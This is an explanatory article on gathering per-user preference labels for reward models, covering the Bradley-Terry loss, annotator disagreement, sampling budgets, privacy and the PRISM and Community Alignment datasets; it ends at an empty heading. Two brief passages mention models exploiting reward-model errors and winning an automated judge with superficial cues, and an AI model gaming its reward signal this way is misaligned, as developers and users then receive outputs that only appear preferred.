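# Collecting user-specific preference data for reward models: study design, disagreement between annotators, and privacy

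## What user-specific preference data is and why reward models need it

Companies that build AI assistants start from a language model, a program that predicts the next piece of text, and then adjust it until people like its answers better. This adjustment usually relies on comparisons, in which a person, called an annotator, looks at two or more responses to the same prompt and picks one. The annotator may be a paid worker, a study participant or a user of a product. The stored choice is called a preference label. A reward model learns from many such labels to score responses, and developers use the scores to train or steer the assistant.

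Most training sets record which response an annotator preferred but not who the annotator was. User-specific preference data attaches a persistent identifier to each label, so researchers can group each person's choices. Some datasets also include facts about the person, such as age or country. Without the identifier, a reward model can only fit the mixture of everyone's preferences, which may not match any one person's.

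### How choices train a language model

InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from GPT-3, is a simple example of this process. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. First, a team of about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which gave between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. OpenAI trained a reward model on these comparisons, which covered about 33,000 prompts, to predict which response a contractor would prefer. In the last step, a reinforcement-learning algorithm trained the assistant to give answers that the reward model scored higher. A penalty kept the assistant close to the version from the first step, because too much training against the score tends to exploit the reward model's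 errors. Contractors preferred answers from a small InstructGPT model to those from a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size.

A reward model can also guide an assistant's output without further training. In best-of-N sampling, the assistant drafts N responses and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. Another common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant directly on the preference labels. DPO relies on the same formula for human choice, so it has the same trouble when people disagree.

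### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

That formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It turns the difference between two scores into a probability. For a prompt *x* and responses *y₁* and *y₂* with scores *r(x, y₁)* and *r(x, y₂)*, the probability that an annotator prefers *y₁* is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

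If two responses have the same score, the annotator is equally likely to pick either one. If the scores differ by 1, the annotator picks the higher-scored response about 73% of the time, and if they differ by 2.2, 90% of the time.

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice that means minimising a loss over the *N* comparisons in the dataset *D*, where *y⁺* is the response the annotator chose and *y⁻* the one they rejected:

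$$L(r) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\in D} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model scores a formal letter 2.2 above a casual one. An annotator who picks the formal letter adds about 0.11 to the training loss, while one who picks the casual letter adds 2.3, and the next training step narrows the gap. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Only the differences matter, because adding the same number to the score of every response to a prompt changes neither the probabilities nor the loss. A score of 3 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the score of another response to the same prompt.

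Nothing in *r(x, y)* stands for the person choosing. The per-person version of the loss gives each annotator *u* a reward function *r_u* and a set of comparisons *D_u*. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, use this form, here written out as an average over a set of people *U*:

$$L(\{r_u\}) = -\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U}\;\frac{1}{|D_u|}\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\in D_u} \log \sigma\big(r_u(x,y^+) - r_u(x,y^-)\big)$$

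This loss differs from the ordinary one in its subscript and in the order of averaging. It averages within each person first and then across people, so someone who gave ten labels counts as much as someone who gave ten thousand. The ordinary loss weights every comparison equally, so a few people who label a lot can have most of the influence. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that at one stage roughly 20 crowdworkers accounted for about 80% of Anthropic's data.

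One way to build *r_u* is to fit a separate reward function for every user, as *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) does. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) instead describes a design in which everyone shares a few basic reward functions and each person has only a short list of weights on them. Both methods require a record of which person made each comparison. *PerSPL* (2026) points out that the free constant can now differ between people as well as between prompts. So if a response scores 3 for one user and 2 for another, that doesn't show that the first user likes it more.

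### The same choice with and without the person

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, write a user-specific dataset as a list of four-part records: prompt, chosen response, rejected response, user. Pooled data merges the labels across people and drops or ignores the fourth part. An invented comparison looks like this in each form:

| Field | User-specific record | Pooled record |
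|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Write to my landlord about the broken boiler. | Write to my landlord about the broken boiler. |
| Chosen response | "Dear Mr Hall, I am writing to report a fault…" | "Dear Mr Hall, I am writing to report a fault…" |
| Rejected response | "Hi! Bad news, the boiler's gone again…" | "Hi! Bad news, the boiler's gone again…" |
| Annotator | P-0412 | (absent) |

Suppose annotator P-0977 sees the same two letters and picks the casual one. The new record is consistent with the first in the user-specific dataset, where they describe two people's tastes, but contradicts it in the pooled dataset. If the developer instead merges labels by majority vote, the third annotator to label the pair decides the outcome.

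### What a pooled model does with a 70/30 split

Take a population in which 70% of users prefer formal answers nine times in ten, and the other 30% prefer casual answers nine times in ten. Across all comparisons the formal answer wins at a rate of

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the predicted rate equals the observed rate of 0.66, so the fitted reward gap is ln(0.66 / 0.34), which is coincidentally also about 0.66. This is far from every user's true gap, which is +2.2 in the first group and −2.2 in the second.

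The minority is poorly served even though the gap is modest. Best-of-N sampling picks the top score however narrow the lead, so whenever the drafts are otherwise alike and include a formal one, the user gets a formal one. Reinforcement learning has much the same effect. In the standard theory, training multiplies the assistant's original odds of writing formally by *e* raised to the gap divided by β, where β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With β at 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, a gap of 0.66 multiplies the odds by more than 700. Everyone then gets formal answers, including the casual group, which would choose that style only one time in ten. Overall, users get the style they would have chosen 66% of the time, compared with 90% if each group got its own style.

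With an even split, the pooled rate is 50% and the gap is zero, so the reward model learns no preference about style even though every user has a strong one. Lee and colleagues illustrate this failure with two users, one who prefers the formal response and one who prefers the casual one. The shared model scores both responses about equally and satisfies neither user.

Knowing which annotator gave each label matters even when a developer is building a single shared assistant. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) argues that the sensible target for such an assistant is the average of people's rewards. In the 70/30 example, the average reward gap is 0.88 and the pooled fit is 0.66, so the two have the same sign, but in other cases they differ. If 60% of people prefer formal answers nine times in ten and 40% prefer casual ones 999 times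 in a thousand, the formal style wins 54% of pooled comparisons, yet the average reward favours the casual style by 1.4, because the pooled rate barely reflects how strongly the minority feels. The paper proves that no method can, in general, recover the average-reward ranking from anonymous labels, but that linking just two labels to the same person is enough for an approximate correction.

They also measured the loss in a simulation with three types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A reward model trained on anonymous labels agreed with the true average reward in 89.6% of test cases. With labels from all three types on every comparison, agreement rose to 93.9%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains the general point in voting terms, saying that pooling comparisons from many evaluators applies an aggregation rule that no one chose openly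 and that depends partly on how the developer sampled the comparisons.

The harm from pooling people's preferences depends on how much they differ, and sometimes they differ little. Dong and colleagues examined five prolific annotators of summaries of Reddit posts. Each agreed with the majority vote on 81% to 87% of comparisons, and most personalised methods did about as well as a pooled reward model. In a synthetic dataset with eight simulated users, one user agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The pooled model failed for that user, but a separate reward model for them did not. Ouyang and colleagues found that their pooled reward model also generalised fairly well to new annotators. It predicted choices with 72.4% accuracy for contractors whose data it was trained on and 69.6% for other contractors. But all the contractors had passed the same screening test and followed the same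 instructions, which probably made them more alike than the public is.

### Why early datasets left the person out

The standard loss did not use an identifier, so keeping one added a privacy burden with little visible benefit. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues also had only one contractor label most comparisons, so those comparisons cannot show disagreement between annotators. They conceded that repeated labelling would help find the places where a single model is unlikely to suit everyone.

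Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness data, about 118,000 comparisons, was similar. Bai and colleagues treated every comparison as a win or loss of equal weight. They sent their workers an anonymous demographic survey and collected no identifying information with it. This protected the workers, but it also meant that nobody could later link the survey answers to the workers' choices. Disagreement was common, with the company's own researchers agreeing with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

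Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two models and vote, is a partial exception. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) lists a user ID, which it calls anonymised, for each of 33,000 conversations, but no demographic fields. The conversations came from more than 13,000 users, or about two and a half each, so an ID usually links very few conversations. Later collections such as PRISM and Community Alignment kept the identifier by design.

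Without user identifiers, a developer cannot distinguish between some very different populations. A population in which every user prefers the formal answer 66% of the time produces exactly the same pooled data as the earlier 70/30 population. Giving everyone formal answers is the best style policy for the first population, but it fails three in ten users in the second. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that this ambiguity is a property of the data and not of any particular training method, because anonymous forced choices reveal only the overall rate and not the source of the disagreement. A 50/50 result, for instance, could come from random choices, two fixed camps, or people with no preference whom the interface forced to choose.

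Asking the same person a question more than once can distinguish the two populations. In the 70/30 population, two strangers give the same answer 55% of the time, whereas one person asked twice gives the same answer 82% of the time, provided they don't simply repeat their first answer from memory. In the uniform population, both figures are 55%. This comparison requires a record of which labels came from the same person.

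### Three demands on the data

Keeping the identifier is only a start, because a useful dataset has to meet three demands that pull against each other.

A reward model needs many labels from each person to learn that person's preferences, because responses differ in length, accuracy, warmth and much else, all at once. If they differed only in formality, five comparisons would be enough, because a user who prefers casual answers nine times in ten would pick them in most of the five with 99% probability. Dong and colleagues tested how well reward models adapt to a new user with 30, 100 and 300 comparisons, while users in PRISM have an average of 5.7 conversations each, by Lee and colleagues' count. Labels also become outdated as preferences change. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) starts from the observation that someone who once wanted concise answers may come to want detailed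 ones while still caring just as much about accuracy.

User-specific preference data needs to include many people and many comparisons from each person, but with a fixed budget, increasing one reduces the other. A budget of 100,000 comparisons allows 5,000 from each of 20 people or five from each of 20,000. If 20 people are drawn at random, a preference shared by 3% of the population is more likely than not to be missing from the sample.

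A preference dataset should also store as little as possible about each person. This conflicts with the need for long records and a broad group of people, since a longer record is easier to recognise and a broader group invites more questions about who its members are. Dong and colleagues name privacy, along with cost and scale, among the main obstacles to collecting such data from real users. Deleting names does not solve the problem. One request for a letter about a boiler reveals almost nothing, but forty prompts stored under the identifier P-0412, about a boiler, a clinic and a child's school, may be enough for a neighbour to work out who wrote them.

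## Deciding whom to ask and how many comparisons each person gives

A team collecting preference labels on a fixed budget has to decide how many people to recruit, how many comparisons each person gives, and how many people judge the same prompt and responses (the overlap). If *n* people give *m* comparisons each and the overlap is *k*, the team pays for *n* × *m* comparisons but covers only *n* × *m* / *k* different prompts, so more overlap means fewer prompts.

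### Three ways to spend 100,000 comparisons

In the earlier example, 70% of people prefer formal answers 90% of the time, and the other 30% prefer casual ones 90% of the time. Suppose only one comparison in ten pairs a formal response with a casual one. In the other nine, the responses differ in accuracy, length or something else, so the choices give no information about formality.

| | Wide | Deep | Shared |
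|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20,000 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Comparisons per person | 5 | 200 | 50 |
| Overlap | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Different prompts | 100,000 | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| Formal-or-casual comparisons per person (average) | 0.5 | 20 | 5 |
| Expected number of people with a preference that 3% of the population holds | 600 | 15 | 60 |

With the wide split, 59% of people never see a formal response next to a casual one, so their labels don't show which style they prefer. About 8% of people (roughly 1,600) see at least two such pairs. Most of them choose the same style each time, which is enough to show that the population contains two groups with different preferences. A reward model could therefore learn from the wide data that people differ over formality, but for most users it could not learn which style they want.

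The deep split shows which style nearly everyone in it prefers, because someone who likes casual answers picks the formal one in only about two of their 20 comparisons. But it includes just 500 people, so an estimate of the share who prefer casual answers could easily be off by four percentage points. Only about 15 people hold the 3% preference, and a reward model could learn their individual quirks as if the whole group shared them. Each person also sees different prompts, so two people's choices may differ because they answered different questions.

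The shared split removes that doubt. The team could form 100 groups of 20 people and give everyone in a group the same 50 prompts, with different prompts for each group. In each set, the choice between responses would depend on formality for about five prompts. Two people with the same preference about formality would agree on about four of those five, and two people with opposite preferences on about one. The team can also estimate how opinion divides on a single prompt, but only roughly, because a response that 66% of the population prefers will usually get between 9 and 17 of the 20 votes. The drawback is that the reward model trains on 5,000 prompts instead of 100,000, so its training data covers far fewer topics and kinds of response.

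### How PRISM and Community Alignment divided their budgets

The two main human datasets have different designs. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a website that connects researchers with paid participants. The participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. All of them filled in a survey, and 1,396 then held 8,011 conversations with language models and rated the responses on a sliding scale. They wrote their own prompts, so each prompt has one annotator. The work paid £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average. Kirk and colleagues put the cost at about £14,850, which works out at 55 pence per comparison, including survey time.

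Community Alignment is larger and collected more from each person. Meta gathered it in two waves in 2025 through a data-labelling company that paid annotators between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). The revised version of February 2026 has 3,603 annotators: 1,192 in India, 703 in Brazil, 672 in the United States, 531 in Italy and 505 in France.

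| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median comparisons per annotator | 19 | 67 |
| Median conversations per annotator | 6 | 26 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Hourly pay | £9 | $28 to $90 |

Community Alignment combines the designs in the budget example. Its 2,582 shared prompts, which Meta prepared in advance to open conversations, account for at least 25,820 comparisons, or 11% of the total. Annotators wrote every later message, so most comparisons have a single annotator.

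In these counts, a "comparison" means judging one set of responses, which often contains more than two. In PRISM, the opening message of a conversation drew up to four responses and each later message drew two. Because participants scored every response, four responses give six ranked pairs, and someone with six conversations and 19 comparisons can supply as many as 49 pairs. Community Alignment annotators picked only the best of four responses, which leaves the order of the other three unknown, as *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) points out. Each choice therefore gives three pairs, and 67 choices give 201. Pairs from the same set are not independent, so three pairs that share a winner give a reward model less information than three separate choices would.

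The Community Alignment paper also reports a survey of 15,000 people, separate from the dataset's 3,603 annotators, that measured how much people within a country differ. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the same five countries. Each person chose among four fixed responses to each of 20 prompts, drawn from a pool of 60. About 5,000 people therefore answered each prompt, which is an extreme version of the shared split.

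MultiPref has four annotations on each of 10,461 items, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). Community Alignment later added ten or more annotators on a prompt, in several countries and languages. Zhang and colleagues call it the first preference dataset in which several people judge the same prompt, setting aside DICES, a collection of safety ratings, but that claim needs qualifying because MultiPref is earlier.

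The human datasets from 2026 are much smaller. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies how assistants should use what they remember about a user, kept 821 judgments from 87 participants, or about nine each. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) collected more from each person, with 21 trained annotators per task giving 100 judgments each on helpfulness or harmlessness. Ten people did both tasks. Researchers can also add labels to an existing collection. For example, *SPICA*, listed in the survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), gathered new human preferences on scenarios derived from PRISM.

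Comparisons from new people also cost more, because a team has to recruit, screen and train each person before it can use their labels. Every Community Alignment annotator first completed ten practice conversations, and Meta removed more than 350 people who failed its quality checks. With the same practice requirement, the wide split in the budget example would need 200,000 practice conversations to obtain 100,000 comparisons. Few teams would pay for that, which is a reason to ask each person for at least a few dozen comparisons.

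### How many comparisons per person are enough

How many comparisons each person needs to give depends on how much the reward model has already learned from other people. *P-GenRM* (2026) describes a reward model that adapts to each user from a few of their past choices. On data from Chatbot Arena, where guessing would score 50%, it predicted users' preferences with 59.8% accuracy when it had one past choice per user, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. Accuracy stopped improving after three, which seems to favor collecting a few comparisons each from many people.

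Three choices may be enough to place a user among types of people represented in the model's training data, but they can't reveal a taste absent from that data. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), like *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, gives each person weights on shared reward functions. On PRISM, the shared functions improved as the training data grew. Using more of them allowed finer distinctions between people but required more labels from each person to estimate the weights. The experiment allowed 40 labels per user, which is four labels per weight with ten shared functions and one per weight with 40.

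Not everyone needs to give the same number of comparisons. A team could ask a few hundred people for a hundred or more comparisons each, to learn the main ways tastes differ, and ask thousands of others for ten or twenty each, to learn how common each taste is. Neither PRISM nor Community Alignment was designed this way, but Community Alignment comes close, because its most active annotator completed 249 conversations and the median annotator completed 26.

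The same reasoning applies when a team trains on only part of a dataset. Dropping comparisons at random reduces the number from each annotator and can leave some annotators with only one. To avoid this, *ResponseRank* creates smaller versions of MultiPref by keeping or dropping all of an annotator's comparisons together.

### When overlap is worth its cost

Having several people rate responses to the same prompts clearly helps when participants otherwise choose their own, as in PRISM, because different people ask different questions. Kirk and colleagues found that older participants asked about elections and travel more than younger ones, and that women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men. In their hypothetical example, men ask more about aliens and GPT-4 is weak on that subject. Men would then rate GPT-4 lower even if men and women wanted exactly the same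 answers.

In PRISM, a small number of participants happened to write near-identical prompts. In one cluster of these prompts, seven religious and seven non-religious participants all asked whether God exists. Preferences still differed within clusters like this one, so different questions cannot explain all of the disagreement. But such clusters are too few and too small to train on.

Studies disagree on how many people should rate each item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) simulated repeated studies that rank AI systems by human ratings. Rankings were more stable when each document had one rating than when half as many documents had two ratings each, so the paper recommends spending the budget on more items. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In its simulations,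 which were based on seven datasets and kept the total number of ratings fixed, collecting as many as 100 ratings per item could make comparisons of two AI models more reproducible.

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number of raters per item rises further once the analysis accounts for each rater's habits across items. It rose from 40 to 100 on DICES by one measure of error, and from 9 to 20 on a dataset of toxicity ratings. A harsh rater lowers the score of every item they rate, so ten ratings from one person carry less information than ten ratings from ten people. This applies to user-specific datasets, which always contain several ratings from each person.

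The conflict comes partly from differences in the questions studied. With a fixed total number of ratings, collecting two per item instead of one halves the number of items and barely shows how opinion divides on each. Collecting 100 per item shows the division well, which matters if the study is also measuring disagreement. However, all three papers are about evaluating finished systems rather than training reward models, which also have to work on prompts that nobody labelled. Variety of prompts probably matters more for training, so Community Alignment's compromise of a shared block plus many individual prompts looks sensible. No experiment has yet shown that 11% is the right size for the shared block.

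### What happens to the people nobody asked

Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to measure how the choice of participants affects everyone else. They drew a group of people and selected whichever of the study's 21 language models that group rated highest on average. They then measured how well that model would suit the whole population if everyone had to use it, based on its average rating and how often people ranked it first when it was one of the models that responded to their opening message. They repeated the draw many times for each kind of group.

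Kirk and colleagues drew some groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people at random from PRISM's representative US sample. Other groups consisted of 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 and over. The researchers looked at how the choice of group affected the population as a whole, and separately at how it affected people who were not male, not white or under 45. They ran the same experiment for the United Kingdom.

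Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that suited people badly, because a few unusual members can shift a small group's average. In a related analysis, even samples of 100 people left the order of the ten best models largely uncertain.

Sampling from only one demographic group tended to hurt the people outside it. In the US results, groups of 100 men served the population worse on average than representative groups of 100. The representative groups also met any given satisfaction threshold at least as often.

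By the same test, the choices of groups of 100 white people suited the US population as a whole better than those of representative groups, but left non-white people worse off. White participants made up most of the sample, so a model that pleased them could raise average satisfaction while pleasing others less. A developer who checked only the average would have concluded that asking white people alone was better.

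Improving the sample by asking more people makes it easier to find the best single model, but it doesn't help users who prefer a different one. In the US sample, the most popular model came first only 45% of the time when it appeared, usually alongside three others. Picking at random among four would give 25%, so the model was well liked, but people preferred another one more than half the time.

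The experiment is limited because the groups chose among finished models instead of training a reward model, and because each participant had rated only about 14 of the 21 models, mostly on topics they chose. But a pooled reward model also follows the average preferences of the people who supplied its labels, so there is good reason to expect similar harm.

### What "representative" means, and who is missing

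PRISM's representative samples cover only the United States and the United Kingdom, the two countries where Prolific could match participants to census figures on age, gender and ethnicity. The matched samples were still somewhat skewed, and Kirk and colleagues corrected part of the skew afterwards. Zhang and colleagues count 473 people in the balanced US and UK subsets.

For the rest of the world, Kirk and colleagues set quotas so that no region would dominate, but they could recruit only people on Prolific. All 6,584 eligible Prolific workers in Africa lived in South Africa. As a result, 78% of PRISM's African-born participants come from that country. Similarly, 94% of participants from the Middle East come from Israel. Kirk and colleagues report that the model Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among African participants than overall, but this is weak evidence about the continent as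 a whole because it is based on 118 people, most of them South African.

Of all participants in the dataset, 65% are white, 59% have a university degree and 48% live in the United States or the United Kingdom. Everyone had to speak fluent English and use a laptop or desktop computer, which excluded people who only go online by phone.

For Community Alignment, Meta instead wanted annotators who resembled each country's users of generative AI in age, gender and education, and its general population in ethnicity. It fell far short of this target. In India, 69% of annotators were men and only 4% were 55 or older. Older annotators struggled with the software and needed help over video calls. In the second wave of collection, Meta sought out groups that the first had missed. Zhang and colleagues then used an algorithm designed for choosing citizens' assemblies to pick a balanced subset in each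 country.

Balancing the subsets meant setting aside 39% of the annotators, which left 2,215 people. Age, gender and ethnicity fall within five percentage points of the target, except for the oldest group in France and Italy, which is within ten. Zhang and colleagues avoid calling these subsets representative because they could not balance education. Even in the balanced Brazilian subset, 73% of people had finished post-secondary education. The ethnic categories are also rough, since the French data only separate immigrants from non-immigrants and the Indian data use three broad groups (Indo-Aryan, Dravidian and other). Most of the comparisons are not in English, but annotators had to read the instructions and explain their choices in English, so people who speak only Hindi or Portuguese could not take part.

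YouGov's survey of 15,000 people can most justifiably be called representative. Its samples matched each country on age, gender, education and region, and in the United States also on race. But each person judged only 20 prompts, all written by someone else.

A sample balanced to match the population may include too few people from a small group to study that group. If the group makes up 3% of the population, a proportional sample of 500 contains about 15 of its members. A team that needs 100 can recruit 100 and then give them less weight when it computes population averages. If those 100 are among 500 participants, the group is 20% of the sample but 3% of the population, so each member gets a weight of 3/20, or 0.15. A reward model that learns each person's preferences separately doesn't need this correction, so it gets the full benefit of the extra people.

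Social scientists have long sent interviewers to people's homes to reach those whom online platforms miss. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) builds on such work, using language models to turn the survey answers of 2,000 people, 100 in each of 20 countries, into about 500,000 synthetic comparisons. For each comparison, a model wrote a prompt, a response that fitted the person's stated values and a response that did not. *PLURAL* has more than twice as many comparisons as Community Alignment and covers many more countries.

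But none of the 2,000 people saw a response, so the comparisons reflect what a language model inferred from their answers rather than choices they made themselves. The comparisons still preserve much of the difference between countries. Across five countries, a classifier could tell where someone came from 78% of the time using the synthetic data, compared with 89% using the original answers. Agarwal and colleagues also wanted people in those five countries to judge the models they had trained on the data, but they could do this only in India, Brazil and Japan because Prolific had too few participants in Malaysia and Zimbabwe.

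## Choosing what each person is shown and asked

A reward model can't learn that someone prefers casual letters if every draft that person sees is formal. It learns only from differences between the responses in a candidate set, the group of responses a person sees together in one comparison. A team therefore has to show each person responses that differ in ways that person cares about, and then decide what to ask about those responses.

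Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a chatbot about struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model that drafts the candidate answers nearly always writes secular ones, a religious annotator can only pick the secular answer they like best. Their labels then look much like everyone else's, however many they give. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* notes that a rating always depends on the question and the candidates.

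### Comparing what people want with what models write

Zhang and colleagues designed their YouGov survey of 15,000 people to find out how often this happens. They first ran an exploratory study in which about 200 people in each of the five countries judged sets of responses and wrote their own. Preferences varied most along two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had found in the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and respect for authority, to secular-rational values, which put more weight on reason and individual choice. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress autonomy and diversity.

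The main survey used 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for a wedding toast or for help with public speaking. For each prompt, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B wrote four short answers that took different positions on one value dimension. The researchers kept one answer from each end of the dimension and one balanced answer, then added the model's default answer as a fourth option. About 70% of the prompts used one of the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions, and the rest concerned gender roles or individualism.

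Choosing a secular-rational or self-expression answer scored 1, a balanced answer 0.5, and a traditional or survival answer 0. Each person's average score on each dimension gave their position on it. In all five countries, most people were near the middle, but a substantial share fell clearly into each of the four corners. The results were similar across countries, perhaps because the prompts were not political.

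Zhang and colleagues then had 21 language models, newer than the 21 in PRISM, answer each of the same prompts 20 times. An automated judge built on GPT-4o decided which side of the balanced answer each response fell on. The judge was right on 80% to 91% of the survey's labelled answers, depending on the language and dimension. In English, nearly every model's average was both secular-rational and self-expressive. Some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi.

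Zhang and colleagues report that the English answers matched 41% of human preference scores. They counted a person as matched if that person scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on each of the two dimensions. The other 59% were more traditional or more survival-oriented than any model.

Participants chose the default Llama answer 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Random choice would give 25%, so the result doesn't mean that 59% of people dislike what the models write. The main analysis left out choices of the default answer, because it usually gave people a second secular-rational or self-expressive option and so skewed the scores. The average American saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions and picked a non-default answer to five or six of them, which left fewer than three choices to score per dimension. Some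 of the measured variety among people is therefore due to chance, and the 41% is only a rough estimate.

### Making one model write four different answers

Developers usually create a candidate set by sampling the same model several times, or several models once each. The responses are drafted independently, so a model that strongly favors one kind of response tends to repeat it. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", all four drafts began with "Of course!" and most asked what was on the user's mind. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into each choice of word, didn't reliably produce responses with a wider range of values.

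Across the survey's prompts, a set of four ordinary drafts included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time and at least one survival answer 30% of the time. If the chance is the same for every prompt, a 15% rate means that each draft has about a 4% chance of being traditional. A team would then need about 23 drafts per prompt to raise the rate to 60%, which is more than any annotator would want to read.

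Zhang and colleagues reached 60% with four drafts by having the model write them together. They asked for "four responses that represent diverse values" without naming any values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. For the procrastination prompt, GPT-4o offered to talk through the task in one new answer, suggested starting with five minutes of work in another, and defended slowing down in a third. The share of sets with a survival answer rose, but only to 53%.

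### Testing whether the new candidates help training

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether a model could learn a preference from each kind of candidate set. They prepared three versions of a dataset using about 6,000 opening prompts from PRISM. In the first, Llama 3.3 70B wrote four responses to each prompt independently. The second kept PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models. In the third, Llama wrote four differing responses together.

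For each of the four values, an automated judge similar to the survey's picked the candidate that best expressed it, as if one annotator with that value had labelled everything. The researchers then tried four ways of teaching two Llama models the preference:

- putting ten of the chosen responses in the model's instructions
- training the model to imitate the chosen responses
- following that imitation training with DPO
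- following it with reinforcement learning

Finally, the judge compared answers from the adapted and original models. A win rate of 50% means that the adapted model was no closer to the target value than before. These are the results for the larger model after DPO:

| Target value | One model, independent drafts | 21 models, independent drafts | One model, drafts written together |
|---|---|---|---|
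| Secular-rational | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
| Traditional | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Self-expression | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |
| Survival | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |

Zhang and colleagues summarize the effect of training as a jump from near chance to around 70–90%. That is roughly right, with many exceptions. With independent drafts from 21 models, training for survival values reached 60–65%, which is below that range but well above chance. With drafts written together, seven of the 24 trained models stayed below 70%. Five of those seven were trained for secular-rational values, which the original models already favored. Giving the model ten examples without training worked well only for self-expression.

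The main weakness of the experiment is that the same judge labelled the training data, supplied the reward in the reinforcement learning and evaluated the results. On 120 comparisons that the researchers labelled by hand, the judge was right 85.8% of the time on the traditional/secular-rational dimension and 78.3% on the other. Zhang and colleagues reply that the test still shows whether a model can learn the judge's preference, even if the judge is sometimes wrong about the values. This is a good defence of the negative result, because training that fails to pick up a preference from a perfectly consistent labeller is unlikely to do better with people.

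The defence is weaker for the positive result. A model could win 82% of comparisons on traditional values by mentioning family and faith in ways that the judge rewards but a traditional person would find clumsy. The training test used no human preferences, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they showed an improvement only on these two dimensions. Still, writing the drafts together requires almost nothing extra, so a team has little reason not to try it.

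A model told to express diverse values may put values into answers where people would rather have none, and the popularity of the default answer in the survey suggests that many would. Community Alignment partly allows for this by including one default response, alongside three written together, in the first set of candidates in each conversation. Every later set has four responses written together, so more than half of the comparisons don't show whether the annotator would have preferred a default response.

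### Using people's own prompts or the same prompts for everyone

People judge answers to their own questions using knowledge that others lack. Someone who asks for a letter to their landlord about the boiler knows whether the landlord is a friend and whether they have complained before. An annotator given the same prompt by a researcher has to imagine these details. Zhang and colleagues list the use of supplied prompts as a limitation of their survey, since people might have applied different criteria to their own prompts.

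PRISM participants wrote all their own prompts, but Kirk and colleagues asked each person to hold two conversations about anything they liked, two about something that reflected their values and two about something controversial in their community. The unguided conversations were more often about recipes, travel or popular culture, and the controversial ones about abortion or the conflict between Israel and Palestine. The kind of conversation also affected which models people liked. Zephyr 7B ranked high on controversial subjects but not in unguided conversations, while the opposite was true of Claude 2. A reward model trained mostly on a person's political conversations may therefore misjudge what that person wants from a recipe.

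Shared prompts make it easier to compare annotators, but the choice of prompts can hide disagreement. For Community Alignment, Llama drafted 1,146 prompts in English on subjects such as writing, travel and career advice, and professional translators put them into the other languages. Meta told the model to avoid politics, health, human rights and several other sensitive subjects. When annotators later wrote their own prompts, Meta encouraged them to bring up religion, politics and family. The shared prompts leave out many of the subjects on which people are most likely to disagree, so they will probably make annotators look more alike than they are.

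A team can also collect prompts from some people and show them to others. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), a study of whether people judge spoken and written answers differently, did this with 100 prompts from PRISM. It collected about nine new ratings of each response in each form and used the original participants' ratings as a baseline. This method gives realistic prompts and several annotators for each, but the new annotators lack the background knowledge of the person who wrote the prompt. It is also expensive, so people rated only some of the 3,113 unguided PRISM conversations for which the study made audio.

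### Five ways to record a preference

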